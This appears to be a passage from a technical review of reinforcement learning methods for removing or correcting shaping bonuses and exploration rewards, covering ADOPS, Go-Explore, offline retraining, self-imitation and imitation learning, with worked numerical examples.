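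Task performance can also be compared with the policy's own earlier returns instead of with a second policy. In *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained robots to move in the style of recorded motions while still doing their tasks. They first trained the policy on the task reward alone and recorded its average return. They then added a bonus for imitating the recordings and required the task return to stay above a chosen fraction of the best average so far.

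When the return drops below this level, the program shifts weight from the bonus to the task reward, and it shifts weight back when the return is above the level. In simulation, a humanoid trained with fixed equal weights failed on stairs and stepping stones. A humanoid trained with the constraint managed both and still imitated the recordings better than one trained on the task alone. On a real four-legged robot, the method reduced mechanical energy use by 14.5%.

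*ConTrack* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule to train robot hands to copy recorded human movements while keeping objects on their intended paths. After each round, it subtracts the current fraction of the best return from the required fraction, multiplies the difference by a small step size, and adds the result to the multiplier. If the designer asks for 90% of the best return and the agent is at 75%, the multiplier rises by 0.15 times the step size.

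A recorded best score is useful for detecting forgetting because it stays fixed, whereas a second policy can get worse along with the first and leave the gap between them unchanged. But if the agent has stopped succeeding altogether, its task reward is always zero, so increasing the weight on that reward won't restore the lost behaviour. The rule would also reduce an exploration bonus just when the agent needed it to find the goal again. The initial phase used by Wen and colleagues also requires a task that the agent can learn without any bonus.

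### Correcting the bonus one action at a time

A single multiplier changes the weight of the bonus everywhere, including in states where the bonus does no harm. Forbes and colleagues designed action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS) to adjust the bonus only for particular actions, when it would make the agent prefer an action that the task reward does not favour or avoid one that it does.

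The agent needs separate estimates of the task return and the bonus return. Let Q be the task return it expects after taking an action, and V the task return it expects from the current state under its current policy. Let W be the bonus return it expects from the current state, and W′ the bonus return from the next state. With the bonus included, the action is worth Q + F + γW′, while the policy's average in that state is V + W. The shortfall of the action is

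D = (V + W) − (Q + F + γW′)

ADOPS adds a correction F₂ to the bonus, and the formula has two cases:

- If Q < V, the action is worse than average for the task, and F₂ = min(0, D − ε), where ε is a tiny positive number. If the bonus makes the action look as good as the average or better, the correction lowers it to just below the average. Otherwise, F₂ is zero.
- If Q ≥ V, the action is at least average for the task, and F₂ = max(0, D). If the bonus makes the action look worse than average, the correction raises it to the average. Otherwise, F₂ is zero.

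The table applies this to cell 3 of the corridor, with a bonus of 0.5 for each step right. All of the estimates depend on the current policy.

| Current policy | Action | Task value Q | Value with bonus | Correction | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always shuttles | Finish | 1 | 1.5 | +0.87 | 2.37 |
| Always shuttles | Turn back | 0 | 2.37 | 0 | 2.37 |
| Always finishes | Finish | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
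| Always finishes | Turn back | 0.81 | 1.665 | just over −0.165 in size | just under 1.5 |

An agent that already finishes will keep finishing, because turning back is now slightly worse. For an agent that always shuttles, the correction only makes the two choices equally good, so it doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to change.

Forbes and colleagues deal with ties by assuming that the learning algorithm settles only on stable policies. Suppose changing one of a policy's actions in one state gives a second policy. The first policy is unstable if the new action looks at least as good as the average under the first policy and the old action looks worse than the average under the second. Shuttling is unstable by this definition, because finishing ties with it under the first policy and beats it under the second. Once the agent finishes even occasionally, finishing has the higher corrected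 value.

The assumption is reasonable for an agent that keeps trying nearby actions. Under this assumption, and with accurate estimates, ADOPS provably leaves the best policies unchanged. Unlike PBIM, it allows episodes that never end and bonuses that depend on later actions. ADOPS can also keep useful bonuses that PBIM and GRM would cancel. For example, a bonus equal to the task reward doubles that reward and cannot change the best policy. PBIM and GRM would cancel this bonus by the end of the episode, whereas the ideal form of ADOPS leaves it unchanged.

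Accurate estimates are harder to get. If the corridor agent finishes from cell 3 only 1% of the time, the average task value there is about 0.050 and the value of turning back is about 0.041. A network whose estimates are off by more than 0.01 could easily apply the wrong case.

### Phasing in the correction

Value estimates are usually worst at the start of training. Forbes and colleagues therefore tried a variant called ADOPES, which multiplies the correction F₂ by a weight that rises from 0 to 1. The agent starts with the unaltered bonus, as it would under an ordinary fading schedule. Instead of losing the bonus by the end of training, it still receives one that is corrected wherever it would mislead.

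Delaying the correction also preserves the bonus's guidance during the initial search. Before the agent has found any task reward, accurate estimates of Q and V are zero for every action, so every action falls under the second case. ADOPS then raises the value of actions with below-average bonuses, which weakens that guidance. ADOPES avoids this, but its guarantee applies only once the weight on the correction has reached 1.

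ADOPES performed best of the methods Forbes and colleagues tried in Montezuma's Revenge, and it beat the constant bonus (p = 0.038). It keeps an adjusted bonus to preserve performance, so this result does not show that an agent could do without one.

### Policy invariance or policy improvement

Lee and colleagues argue that research on shaping has focused on the wrong goal. Designers add a bonus because they want a better policy than the task reward alone would produce. Policy invariance guarantees only that the best possible policy stays the same, and an agent may never get close to that policy. They define *policy improvement* as doing at least as well on the task as a policy the designer could have trained anyway.

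Supporters of invariance accept much of this. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which takes its potentials from a language model, notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. Bahrpeyma treats the invariance theorems as showing that shaping is safe, not that it helps.

The experiment with potential-based shaping is weaker evidence than Lee and colleagues suggest. They used the bonus at each step as the potential, so the agent received γ times the next bonus minus the current one. If a robot earns a steady bonus of 1 for walking well and γ is 0.99, it receives −0.01 per step, which gives it almost no encouragement to keep walking. A reward for the current step is often a poor estimate of how promising a state is. Many of the bonuses also penalise actions, and a potential that depends on the action loses the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal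 policy, unless the agent adds the potential back when choosing actions.

The poor result shows only that this potential did not help, which is consistent with the theorem. It does not support their interpretation that the invariance guarantee rarely holds in practice.

HEPO is not guaranteed to reach the best policy, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. In the corridor, for example, the constraint allows an agent to shuttle forever if the bonus-only policy does the same. Forbes and colleagues raise the same objection to EIPO. If its task-only policy were optimal, the constraint would force the mixed policy to be optimal too, but the task-only policy is still learning and can get stuck.

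The lack of a guarantee matters more for HEPO than for a bonus that fades to zero, because HEPO's final policy may still be a compromise between the task and the bonus. ADOPS suggests that a designer can have both invariance and improvement, but the evidence comes from one game, and neither team compared ADOPS with HEPO.

### What the methods cost

EIPO and HEPO both train a second policy. HEPO needs no additional trajectories, because its two policies share the usual number of them, but it does need more memory and computation. Lee and colleagues expect these extra requirements to hinder its use with large language models. Using the best score so far avoids the need for a second policy. ADOPS uses value estimates instead of a second policy, but these have to be accurate for individual actions.

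All of these methods also need to measure the task reward during training, and sparse rewards make this slow. If one policy succeeds in 2% of episodes and another in 4%, each must run for about 580 episodes before the difference is twice its standard error. A fast simulator can run these quickly, but a physical robot cannot, and having a person judge each attempt would be expensive. Value estimates reduce the number of episodes needed, but an agent that has rarely succeeded has little data to learn them from.

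## Keeping the successful trajectories and training again without the bonus

Most of the methods so far require a single policy to keep its learned behaviour after the bonus is removed. A designer can instead save the policy's successful trajectories, discard the policy, and train a new one on the saved data using only the task reward. Later changes to the original network don't affect the saved trajectories, and the new policy is never trained with the bonus, so there is no bonus to remove later.

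This approach does not need the Retention premise, but it assumes that a learner can get a good policy from experience that a different policy collected. It depends on Discovery and Ranking as much as before.

### What a stored success contains

Suppose the corridor agent with b = 0.5 turns back from cell 3 ten times before it steps into cell 4. A new policy that imitates the record copies the ten detours as well as the route to the goal. The record contains ten steps left and one step right from cell 3, so the new policy finishes with probability 1/11 on each visit to that cell. Its average task return from cell 0 is about 0.25 instead of 0.729.

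A new policy that learns values does better with the same record. Under the task reward alone, finishing from cell 3 is worth more than turning back, so the policy learns to finish at once. It can also join the start of one trajectory to the end of another, which may give a better route than any in the record. However, value estimates can be badly wrong when the learner has only a fixed record to check them against.

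### Go-Explore

Go-Explore, which a team at Uber AI introduced in 2019, separates the search from the learning. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) attributes the failures of earlier exploration methods to two faults. In detachment, the agent loses track of how to get back to a promising area. In derailment, the random actions it takes to explore stop it from reaching a distant state again.

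Their remedy is an archive. The program groups similar states into cells, for example by shrinking the game's image until similar screens look the same. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a cell from the archive, favouring those it has seldom visited.
2. It returns to that cell by restoring a saved state of the simulator.
3. It explores from there with up to 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one so that it moves in a consistent direction.
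4. It stores every new cell with the actions that led there. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, it replaces the old record.

Novelty guides this search, as it would with an exploration bonus, but it affects only where the next attempt starts. It is never added to the reward, so there is no bonus to remove afterwards.

Ecoffet and colleagues compared these two uses of novelty on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a given shelf out of four, two of which were behind latched doors. The arm earned a reward only when the object was on the correct shelf. Go-Explore's search found successful trajectories for every shelf in 20 million frames. A standard agent with a novelty bonus based on the same cells found none in 2 billion frames. This agent earned bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably.

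### Training backwards from the end

The stored trajectories are lists of actions, and a small disturbance can make them useless. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a 500-step sequence plays out as recorded less than 1% of the time. Go-Explore therefore has a second phase, which trains a neural network with reinforcement learning. This phase uses a modified version of the backward algorithm, which other researchers had developed for use with a human demonstration.

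The program starts the agent near the end of a stored trajectory and trains it until it can match the trajectory's score from there. It then keeps moving the starting point a little earlier and retraining the agent until it can play from the beginning. In the Atari games, the simulator now repeats the agent's previous action at random times, so the agent has to learn to recover.

The 40-choice task from earlier shows why this works. An agent that starts at the last choice succeeds half the time by guessing, whereas one that has to guess all 40 choices succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. Suppose the agent learns each choice to 99% reliability before the start moves back. Once the start reaches the first choice, the agent has to guess only that one, so it succeeds in 0.5 × 0.99³⁹, or about 34%, of its first attempts. The success rate therefore stays high enough throughout training for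 most batches to contain something to learn from.

The table compares the search with the trained policies on six of the 11 hard Atari games in the study. The search column averages the best result from each of 50 searches, and the last column gives the policies' average score with random disturbances.

| Game | Average human | Best earlier method | Found by the search | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
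| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 11,618 | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 26,364 | 60,529 | 95,756 |
| Pitfall | 6,463 | 0 | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Solaris | 12,326 | 3,282 | 20,306 | 19,671 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 3,906 | 13,385 | 7,588 |
| Venture | 1,187 | 1,916 | 3,074 | 2,281 |

The trained policy did better than the search in seven of the 11 games, tied in one and did worse in three. Part of the improvement came from giving each policy trajectories from ten searches, which let it follow the best of them. In Gravitar the policy fell 43% short of the search, so storing a successful trajectory does not guarantee that the trained policy can repeat it.

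The scores were much higher when the cells recorded the room, the player's position and (in Montezuma's Revenge) the level and keys. The policies averaged 1,731,645 in Montezuma's Revenge, above the human world record of 1.2 million, and 102,571 in Pitfall, where the maximum is 112,000. On the robot task, 198 of 200 runs produced a reliable policy.

These results were far better than anything a bonus had achieved at the time, but retraining took 10 billion frames for most of the Atari games, which is more than five years of play at normal speed.

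### Searching without saved states

Restoring a saved state is easy in a simulator but usually impossible outside one. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that learns to return to earlier states instead. Its policy receives the next cell on a stored route as a goal and earns a reward of 1 for reaching it, or 3 for the last cell. With the detailed cells, it averaged 97,728 in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall. Both scores beat the best earlier methods and the average human but are well below those of the version that restores saved states.

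This version trains its policy during the search, so it needs no second phase. It also reintroduces a shaping bonus by rewarding the policy for reaching cells as well as for scoring points. The designer can keep this bonus because the policy takes its goal as an input and can still receive a useful goal at the end.

The program can also return to a cell by replaying the stored actions, but this uses up steps in the episode. *TopoExplore* (2026) calculates how many remain for exploration on a grid. If an episode lasts T steps and the route to a cell takes ℓ steps, T − ℓ remain. With T = 100, a cell 90 steps away leaves ten steps, and cells more than 100 steps from the start can't be reached. Restoring saved states removes both limits. *TopoExplore* keeps Go-Explore's archive but adds a score based on homology, the mathematics of holes in shapes, when choosing cells.

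Other successors use learned models for more of the search. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) compares several of them. XTX returns to earlier states by imitating stored trajectories, then explores with a curiosity bonus. IGE uses a language model to choose the most promising stored state and explore from it. The paper's own method, GLoW, also uses a language model for both steps, but bases the choice of state on estimates of value. The comparison covers only the search, so it provides little evidence about whether a policy trained afterwards would keep the behaviour.

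### Offline retraining

Go-Explore needs a great deal of new experience in its second phase. Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Pretraining for Online RL*, do without any. Their method, OOO, has two policies:

1. A search policy learns from the task reward plus an exploration bonus. It may start from previously recorded data, and it collects all the new experience.
2. When the budget for interaction runs out, the program trains a fresh policy on everything in the record, using the task reward alone. Learning from a fixed record in this way is called offline reinforcement learning.

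They illustrate the method with a point that has to reach an apple on the far side of a wall. The 100 recorded trajectories all go over the wall, but the route under it is much shorter. When trained further without a bonus, the agent stays close to the recorded route. With a count-based bonus of about 5/√n for the nth visit, it explores widely and sometimes reaches the apple by going under the wall.

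However, a bonus that large exceeds the apple's reward of 1 until about the 25th visit to a spot, so the search policy keeps wandering and performs worse than the policy trained without a bonus. None of the trajectories it collected is optimal, but a new policy trained on them finds the short route.

The new policy has to be pessimistic about actions missing from the record. Suppose every recorded action in some state leads to a return of 1, and the network wrongly estimates 3 for an action nobody tried. An agent that can act will try it and correct the error, but a learner with only the record cannot, so the overestimate spreads to the estimates for earlier states.

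Implicit Q-learning (IQL), the method that Mark and colleagues use most, avoids this by never estimating values for unrecorded actions. It estimates the value of a state by averaging the values of the recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones. If half of the recorded actions in a state are worth 1 and half are worth 0, an ordinary average is 0.5, but the weighting that Mark and colleagues use in their mazes gives 0.9. The policy then copies recorded actions, favouring those worth more than this estimate.

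Successes can be so rare in the record that the learner seldom trains on them. If 100 of a million recorded steps earned the reward, about one in 39 random batches of 256 steps would include a rewarded step. In the harder tasks, the program therefore draws a fixed share of each batch from the rewarded steps.

### How much retraining gains

Mark and colleagues report three headline gains, each averaged over five runs per task.

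| Method for comparison | Tasks | Its score | Score with OOO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, no bonus | six hand and kitchen tasks | 66.7 | 84.3 | 26% |
| Cal-QL, no bonus, short training | the same six | 65.6 | 75.0 | 14% |
| RLPD with an exploration bonus | two walking tasks with sparse rewards | 27.5 | 73.0 | 165% |

The comparisons with IQL and Cal-QL, another method that starts from recorded data, test the bonus and retraining together, because OOO used both and the other methods used neither. The gains with Cal-QL were also uneven. Its score rose from 65 to 97 on one kitchen task, but fell from 85 to about 72 on another and slightly on a third.

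The comparison with RLPD, which starts with no recorded data, is more informative about removing a bonus. Both policies benefited from a bonus-driven search, but only one went through retraining. In some runs the search policy never reached the goal when tested, although the policy trained on its experience did. The search policies' scores varied widely between runs, so the exact figure of 165% means little, but the retrained policies clearly did better.

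Among other changes, retraining gives the policy a fresh network. This can improve performance by itself, because neural networks can fit their early data so closely that they learn poorly from later data. To isolate the bonus's effect, Mark and colleagues also trained a fresh policy on the same record with the bonus left in. That policy did substantially worse than one trained on the task reward alone, which is unusually direct evidence that the bonus itself was hurting performance.

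Waiting for the bonus to fade would not have helped, because it stayed well above zero throughout training in both tasks where it was tracked, and in a maze task it grew.

Other comparisons show that the outcome depends heavily on the retraining method. Mark and colleagues tried TD3, a standard algorithm without pessimism, on two tasks, and it failed to learn a useful policy in either because its value estimates exploded. Leaving out the extra weight on successes hurt performance in sparse-reward tasks. In the maze, a policy that began from an earlier retrained network did much worse than one trained from scratch. Training from scratch takes up to two million updates, and they warn that the results can be sensitive to the settings, which are hard to choose without trying the policy in the environment.

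### Two learners side by side

The program can also train the task-only policy during the search, as EIPO does. Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, train a search policy on the task reward plus a bonus. A task-only policy learns from the same experience but never acts during training.

The search policy and the task-only policy prefer different actions, so some versions of the method correct for this by weighting each recorded action. The weight is the action's probability under the task-only policy divided by its probability under the search policy. If these are 90% and 10%, the action counts nine times. If the policies differ greatly, a few actions can dominate the training.

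Schäfer and colleagues tested this in two small environments. In DeepSea, the agent has to make an unbroken series of correct moves down a grid. In Hallway, it has to walk to a goal and stay there, which conflicts with a bonus for moving on. Decoupling made learning less sensitive to the size of the bonus and how fast it decayed. The task-only policy also needed up to 40% fewer episodes.

The average results are less impressive. With one common algorithm and a count-based bonus, the decoupled version had a higher average return than the ordinary one in four of 11 tasks and a lower one in six, although two of those differences were tiny. It gained most in the longer Hallway tasks. With 30 cells to the goal and none beyond, decoupling raised the average return from −0.33 to 0.55. In DeepSea with 14 rows, it lowered the average return from 0.94 to 0.65. Schäfer and colleagues attribute the failures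 to the growing difference between the two policies. A penalty that kept the policies close made the returns steadier.

A more basic difficulty is that a learner seems to need to act on its own mistakes to learn from them. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney trained pairs of identical networks on the same stream of experience, with only one of each pair choosing the actions. The passive network generally failed to learn what the active one learned. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, on average across 57 Atari games.

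*Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues, 2021) uses the task-only policy together with a search policy, trained on the bonus alone, to choose actions. The program multiplies the probabilities the two policies assign to each action and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the task-only policy favours right over left by 60% to 40% and the search policy favours left by 80% to 20%, the agent goes left 73% of the time.

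Whitney and colleagues tested the decoupled method on four simulated control tasks, each with an ordinary version and a version that made exploration hard. A single policy trained on both rewards did much worse than a policy trained without the bonus in two of the ordinary versions, and worse in two of the hard ones. The decoupled method never did worse than the policy trained without the bonus. Letting the task-only policy test its own estimates probably helps, although they did not isolate this effect.

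They also tried a single policy with separate value estimates for the two rewards, similar to PIES before it reduces the weight on the bonus. This never did better than adding the bonus to the reward.

### Self-imitation

Self-imitation learning keeps a single policy and trains it on its own past successes alongside its new experience. Oh and colleagues proposed it in *Self-Imitation Learning* (2018). For each stored step, the program minimises

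−log π(a|s) × max(R − V(s), 0)

where π(a|s) is the probability of repeating the stored action, R is the return that followed it and V(s) is the agent's current estimate for the state. A stored action that led to 0.9 gets a weight of 0.8 if the agent now expects 0.1. If the agent already expects 0.9, the weight is zero.

This filters the detours out of the corridor record. Turning back from cell 3 gave a task return of at most 0.81, while finishing gave 1. Once the agent's estimate for cell 3 is above 0.81, it copies only the step into the goal. The filter works only if the stored returns leave out the bonus, because with b = 0.5 included, turning back can look better than finishing.

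The filter should also help after a bonus ends. If the agent starts to lose a behaviour, its value estimates fall below the returns of the stored successes, and the program starts copying those successes again. Replaying old experience to prevent forgetting has a similar effect, but self-imitation concentrates on whatever the agent currently undervalues.

Copying successes can also help an agent explore further. In one of the paper's examples, an agent needs a key to open a door that leads to the next reward. With self-imitation, it learned to pick up the key soon after first doing so by chance, and could then discover the door. Oh and colleagues found the method competitive with the best count-based bonuses of the time.

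Self-imitation learning has worked less well for robots. *Episodic Self-Imitation Learning with Hindsight* (Dai, Liu and Bharath, 2020) reports that the original method performs poorly in continuous control with sparse rewards. The paper's method imitates entire episodes and uses hindsight, which treats whatever an episode reached as if it had been the goal. A selection step keeps the agent from learning undesirable behaviour from these relabelled episodes.

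### Language models trained on their own successes

Developers can fine-tune a language model in much the same way, by sampling several attempts at each task, keeping those that earn the task reward, and training the model to reproduce them.

Suppose a model has two methods for a type of problem, a good one that works 90% of the time and a poor one that works 10% of the time. If it uses the good method in 20% of attempts and the poor one in the rest, its success rate is 26%, and 69% of its successes come from the good method. If fine-tuning on these successes makes the model use each method as often as it appears among them, the success rate rises to 65%, and to 86% after another round. A model that never used the good method would gain nothing, so it may still need a bonus or some other aid to produce the first examples.

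A designer who retrains from stored trajectories can also shuffle them, which reduced forgetting in experiments by Shen and colleagues. In ordinary training, an agent learns from its successes in the order it finds them.

*Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) combines self-imitation with a bonus for using tools and taking more turns. Self-imitation improved language-model agents' results on simulated household tasks and online shopping at both model sizes tested. On competition mathematics, where the models could run code, it raised the score on one year's problems and slightly lowered it on another's.

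The paper traces this unevenness to the stored successes. Some contained many tool calls, and imitating them quickly increased the number of turns and made training unstable. The models also needed the bonus, because without it they tended to reason in text instead of using the tools. A policy that imitates successes a bonus helped to produce may therefore learn the habits the bonus encouraged, even if it never receives the bonus itself.

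Judging individual steps is one way to separate useful actions from habits. *QLASS* (2025) arranges a language agent's attempts at a task in a tree that branches where they diverge. It estimates the value of each step from the final outcomes, then uses those estimates to guide the agent's choices. A step that appears in many successful attempts gets little credit if attempts without it do just as well.

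### Lucky successes

Keeping only the successful trajectories also keeps some that succeeded by luck. Suppose that one action earns 1 in a tenth of attempts and nothing otherwise, while another always earns 0.5. If the agent expects 0.5, self-imitation copies the risky action whenever it earns 1, ignores it when it fails, and never copies the safe action. The agent's ordinary training works against this bias, but fine-tuning on successes alone leaves it uncorrected.

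Keeping the failed attempts as well solves this problem. A learner like IQL, trained on all the attempts, will correctly estimate the gamble's value as 0.1. The extra weight on rewarded steps partly undoes this. If the program samples those steps ten times as often as the rest, the estimate rises to about 0.53. With γ = 0.9, that is higher than the value of a certain success seven steps later.

Saved states make lucky trajectories easier to find. Suppose a route includes five jumps, each of which succeeds once in 1,000 random tries. A search that saves its progress after each jump needs about 5,000 tries, while one that restarts from the beginning needs about 10¹⁵. This is a great advantage if practice can make the jumps reliable, but if they depend on chance events outside the agent's control, backward training cannot make the route reliable.

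Go-Explore's archive doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it replaces a stored route with any that scores higher or is shorter. Ecoffet and colleagues say that lucky sequences were not a major obstacle in their experiments but could be in other environments. Searching with a policy in an environment that already includes the randomness would reveal them earlier. A check that needs less computation is to restart a trained agent from several points along a stored route and measure how often it succeeds from each.

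### Too few successes

How many successful trajectories a designer needs depends on whether the new policy can make further attempts during training. Backward training can work from a single trajectory, because the agent generates new attempts around it. Offline retraining uses only the recorded trajectories. If an action succeeds once in that data, the learner has too little evidence to predict whether it would succeed again, and it has no examples of how to recover from a mistake.

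Mark and colleagues got useful policies from limited data. In one task, a robot hand had to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail, but the demonstrations ended before the hand lifted the hammer. IQL scored 6 after further training, while OOO scored 104. In a maze where they had deleted all data near the goal, OOO reached the goal 21% of the time and IQL never did. When Cal-QL did the searching in that maze, retraining also scored zero, because the data contained no successes for the task reward to rank above the failures.

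### A search that found only one kind of solution

Retraining without the bonus does not undo the bonus's influence on which trajectories the search found. If every successful trajectory in the apple task had gone over the wall, a pessimistic learner would have gone over the wall too, even though the task reward ranks the shorter route higher, because such a learner assigns low value to routes missing from its data.

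Whitney and colleagues give two examples of how the search affects this. In one hallway, a reward of up to 0.1 lay near the start and a reward of 1 at the far end. An agent without a bonus settled for the small reward, while their exploring agent moved on to the large one. In another hallway, the only goal was a tiny spot near the start, and the agent without a bonus found it sooner because it kept moving randomly around the same area.

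The designer's choice of cells has a similar effect in Go-Explore. If two different solutions pass through the same cells, the archive keeps only the one with the higher score or the shorter route. The robot-arm search did find varied solutions, such as throwing the object onto the shelf or setting it down gently, and Ecoffet and colleagues trained on several trajectories at once.

A designer can run several searches with different bonuses and pool the successful trajectories, because the task-only policy doesn't depend on which bonus led to each success. A single policy trained on all the bonuses would instead have to satisfy them at the same time.

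## Comparison with human demonstrations and imitation

A search guided by a bonus can take billions of steps to find its first success. If someone already knows how to do the task, they can instead give the designer a successful trajectory by demonstrating it before training begins, so the Discovery premise is no longer in doubt.

A policy that only copies an expert seldom gets much better than the expert, so many methods also train it on the task reward. The imitation objective can then limit the policy's performance, much as a shaping bonus can, and the designer has to decide when to remove the objective.

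### Behaviour cloning and compounding errors

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. The program takes every state s in the demonstrations, together with the action a that the expert chose there, and adjusts the policy π to make those choices more likely:

maximise Σ log π(a|s), summed over the recorded pairs of states and actions

Imitating recorded demonstrations needs neither a reward nor trial and error, but the policy learns only about states that the expert visited. After one mistake, the policy may be in a state unlike any in the record, where a second mistake is more likely.

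Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake in 1% of the states the expert visits, and an episode lasts 100 steps. In the worst case, the policy never gets back on course, and every step from the first mistake onwards counts as lost. It completes only 37% of episodes without a mistake and loses about 37 steps per episode on average. If it could recover from each mistake immediately, it would lose an average of one step per episode.

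Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that a cloned policy performs worse than the expert by at most T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the policy's error rate on the states the expert visits. One factor of T reflects the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other reflects the number of steps that mistake can spoil. For an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the bound is 100 steps, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than that. At an error rate of 0.1%, the worst case loses about 4.9 steps in a 100-step episode and 18.8 in a 200-step one, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

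DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, gives the policy practice in recovering from its own mistakes:

1. The program clones the expert.
2. It lets the cloned policy act and records the states that the policy reaches.
3. The expert says which action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. The program adds these answers to the record, trains a new policy on all of it and returns to step 2.

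The policy then falls short of the expert by roughly uTε at most, where ε is now the error rate on the states the policy itself visits and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the shortfall if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can undo any mistake in a single step, u is 1, and an error rate of 1% over 100 steps leads to a shortfall of about 1 at most, instead of up to 100.

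If mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid this in general, even if it can query the expert throughout training. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the paper also proves that behaviour cloning achieves a loss of order |S|T²/N, where |S| is the number of states and N the number of demonstrations. DAgger therefore can't improve on cloning in the worst case, but it helps in tasks where the learner can recover from mistakes.

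*Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (Koprulu, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that querying an expert about the agent's mistakes can be arduous or impossible. For example, a person who can guide a robot arm through a task may struggle to say how they would have moved it from an awkward position it reached by itself. An agent that trains on the task reward practises recovering from such positions without an expert to label each state.

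### An expert the learner cannot copy

Suppose an expert stacks blocks quickly, and 99% of the towers stay up. The learner is clumsier, so its towers always fall when it stacks at that speed. It could succeed by stacking slowly, but the expert never demonstrates that. A cloned policy stacks quickly and fails every time. More demonstrations won't help, because they only make the policy copy the expert's speed more exactly. DAgger won't help either if the expert answers every query with the action they would take themselves.

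The expert could slow down for the learner, but doing that well would require knowing what the learner can manage, which may be harder than building the tower.

Slow stacking scores higher than fast stacking under a task reward of 1 for a standing tower, but the learner still has to discover it. A temporary bonus for each block in place might help it do so. Trajectories that an agent finds for itself have an advantage over human demonstrations, because the agent has carried out each of them at least once. It may have succeeded by luck, but it did not use a method that requires a more skilful body.

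### A decaying imitation term

Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, combined cloning with reinforcement learning to train a simulated robot hand to move a ball to a target, turn a pen to a given angle, open a latched door and hammer in a nail. They had 25 demonstrations of each task. Cloned policies usually failed. In the hammer task, these policies often picked up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail.

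Their method, demonstration augmented policy gradient (DAPG), uses the demonstrations twice. Cloning provides the starting policy. Each later update then combines ordinary reinforcement learning with an extra push towards the demonstrated actions, whose weight is

0.1 × 0.95ᵏ × (the largest advantage in the current batch)

where k is the number of updates so far. The last factor keeps the push in proportion to the ordinary update. The extra push matters because the demonstrations become useful at different times. An agent that can't yet hold the hammer gains little from seeing how to swing it.

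Rajeswaran and colleagues made the push decay because they expected it to bias the policy once the agent had caught up with the demonstrations. Most of the push was gone by the time the agents reached a 90% success rate, which took 30 to 55 updates depending on the task. By then, 0.95ᵏ had fallen to between 21% and 6%. The results were not very sensitive to the starting weight or the rate of decay, which suggests that the timing of the withdrawal need not be precise. They don't show how much worse a permanent push would have been.

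The expert's influence can outlast the imitation term. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes DAPG policies as outperforming the demonstrations while keeping their style. If a human-looking grip and a strange one earn the same task reward, further training puts little pressure on the policy to change its grip. The designers were pleased to keep the human-looking grip here, but an expert's bad habits could survive in the same way.

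### Handing over control

An expert can also help by acting for part of each episode. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), a fixed guide policy takes the first h steps and the learner takes the rest. The guide may be a cloned policy or a hand-written program. At first h covers nearly the whole episode. Whenever the two together perform well enough, the algorithm reduces h, until the learner acts alone. This resembles Go-Explore's backward training, but it needs no saved states because the guide takes the agent to each starting point.

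In Uchendu and colleagues' theorem, the guide only has to visit the states that the best policy visits, even if it chooses the wrong actions there. With such a guide, the number of samples that simple random exploration needs grows polynomially with the length of the task, whereas it can grow exponentially without one.

The method was tested on a simulated robot arm that worked from camera images. The table gives success rates for lifting any object and for lifting one particular object out of several.

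| Demonstrations | Any object, cloning only | Any object, jump-start | Particular object, cloning only | Particular object, jump-start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19% | 91% | 5% | 54% |
| 200 | 23% | 92% | 16% | 52% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 93% | 30% | 52% |
| 20,000 | 92% | 95% | 48% | 55% |

A weak guide was therefore enough, and a thousand times as many demonstrations added very little. But the method did not always help. On a task where a robot hand opened a door, the jump-start version scored 29, compared with 50 for an agent that learned from the full set of recorded data and then trained further in the usual way.

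Uchendu and colleagues also show that without a gradual handover, a policy can lose much of what it has learned. They trained a policy to a moderate level and then continued training with a new, untrained value network, whose poor estimates led to updates that damaged the policy. A policy trained only on demonstrations has the same problem, because cloning produces no value estimates.

Performance can drop even when guidance from an earlier policy is removed gradually. Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Transfer using Reward Shaping*, reused a policy from an easier version of a task. The agent followed the old policy with a probability that started at 1 and fell by 1% per episode. In a harder version of Mountain Car, the agent performed well at first, got worse as it used the old policy less, and then improved again.

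The agent's initial value estimates caused this. Every step in Mountain Car gives a reward of −1, and all the estimates started at −250. When the old policy guiding the agent took an action, the new target for that action was −1 − 250 = −251, so its estimate dropped below those of untried actions. Except near the goal, each good action by the guide therefore led the agent to prefer a different one. In a pole-balancing task, the steps earned 0 and the estimates started at 0, so the guide's actions did not change them. Starting those estimates at −1 fixed the problem, because the estimate for every action the guide took then rose above those of untried actions.

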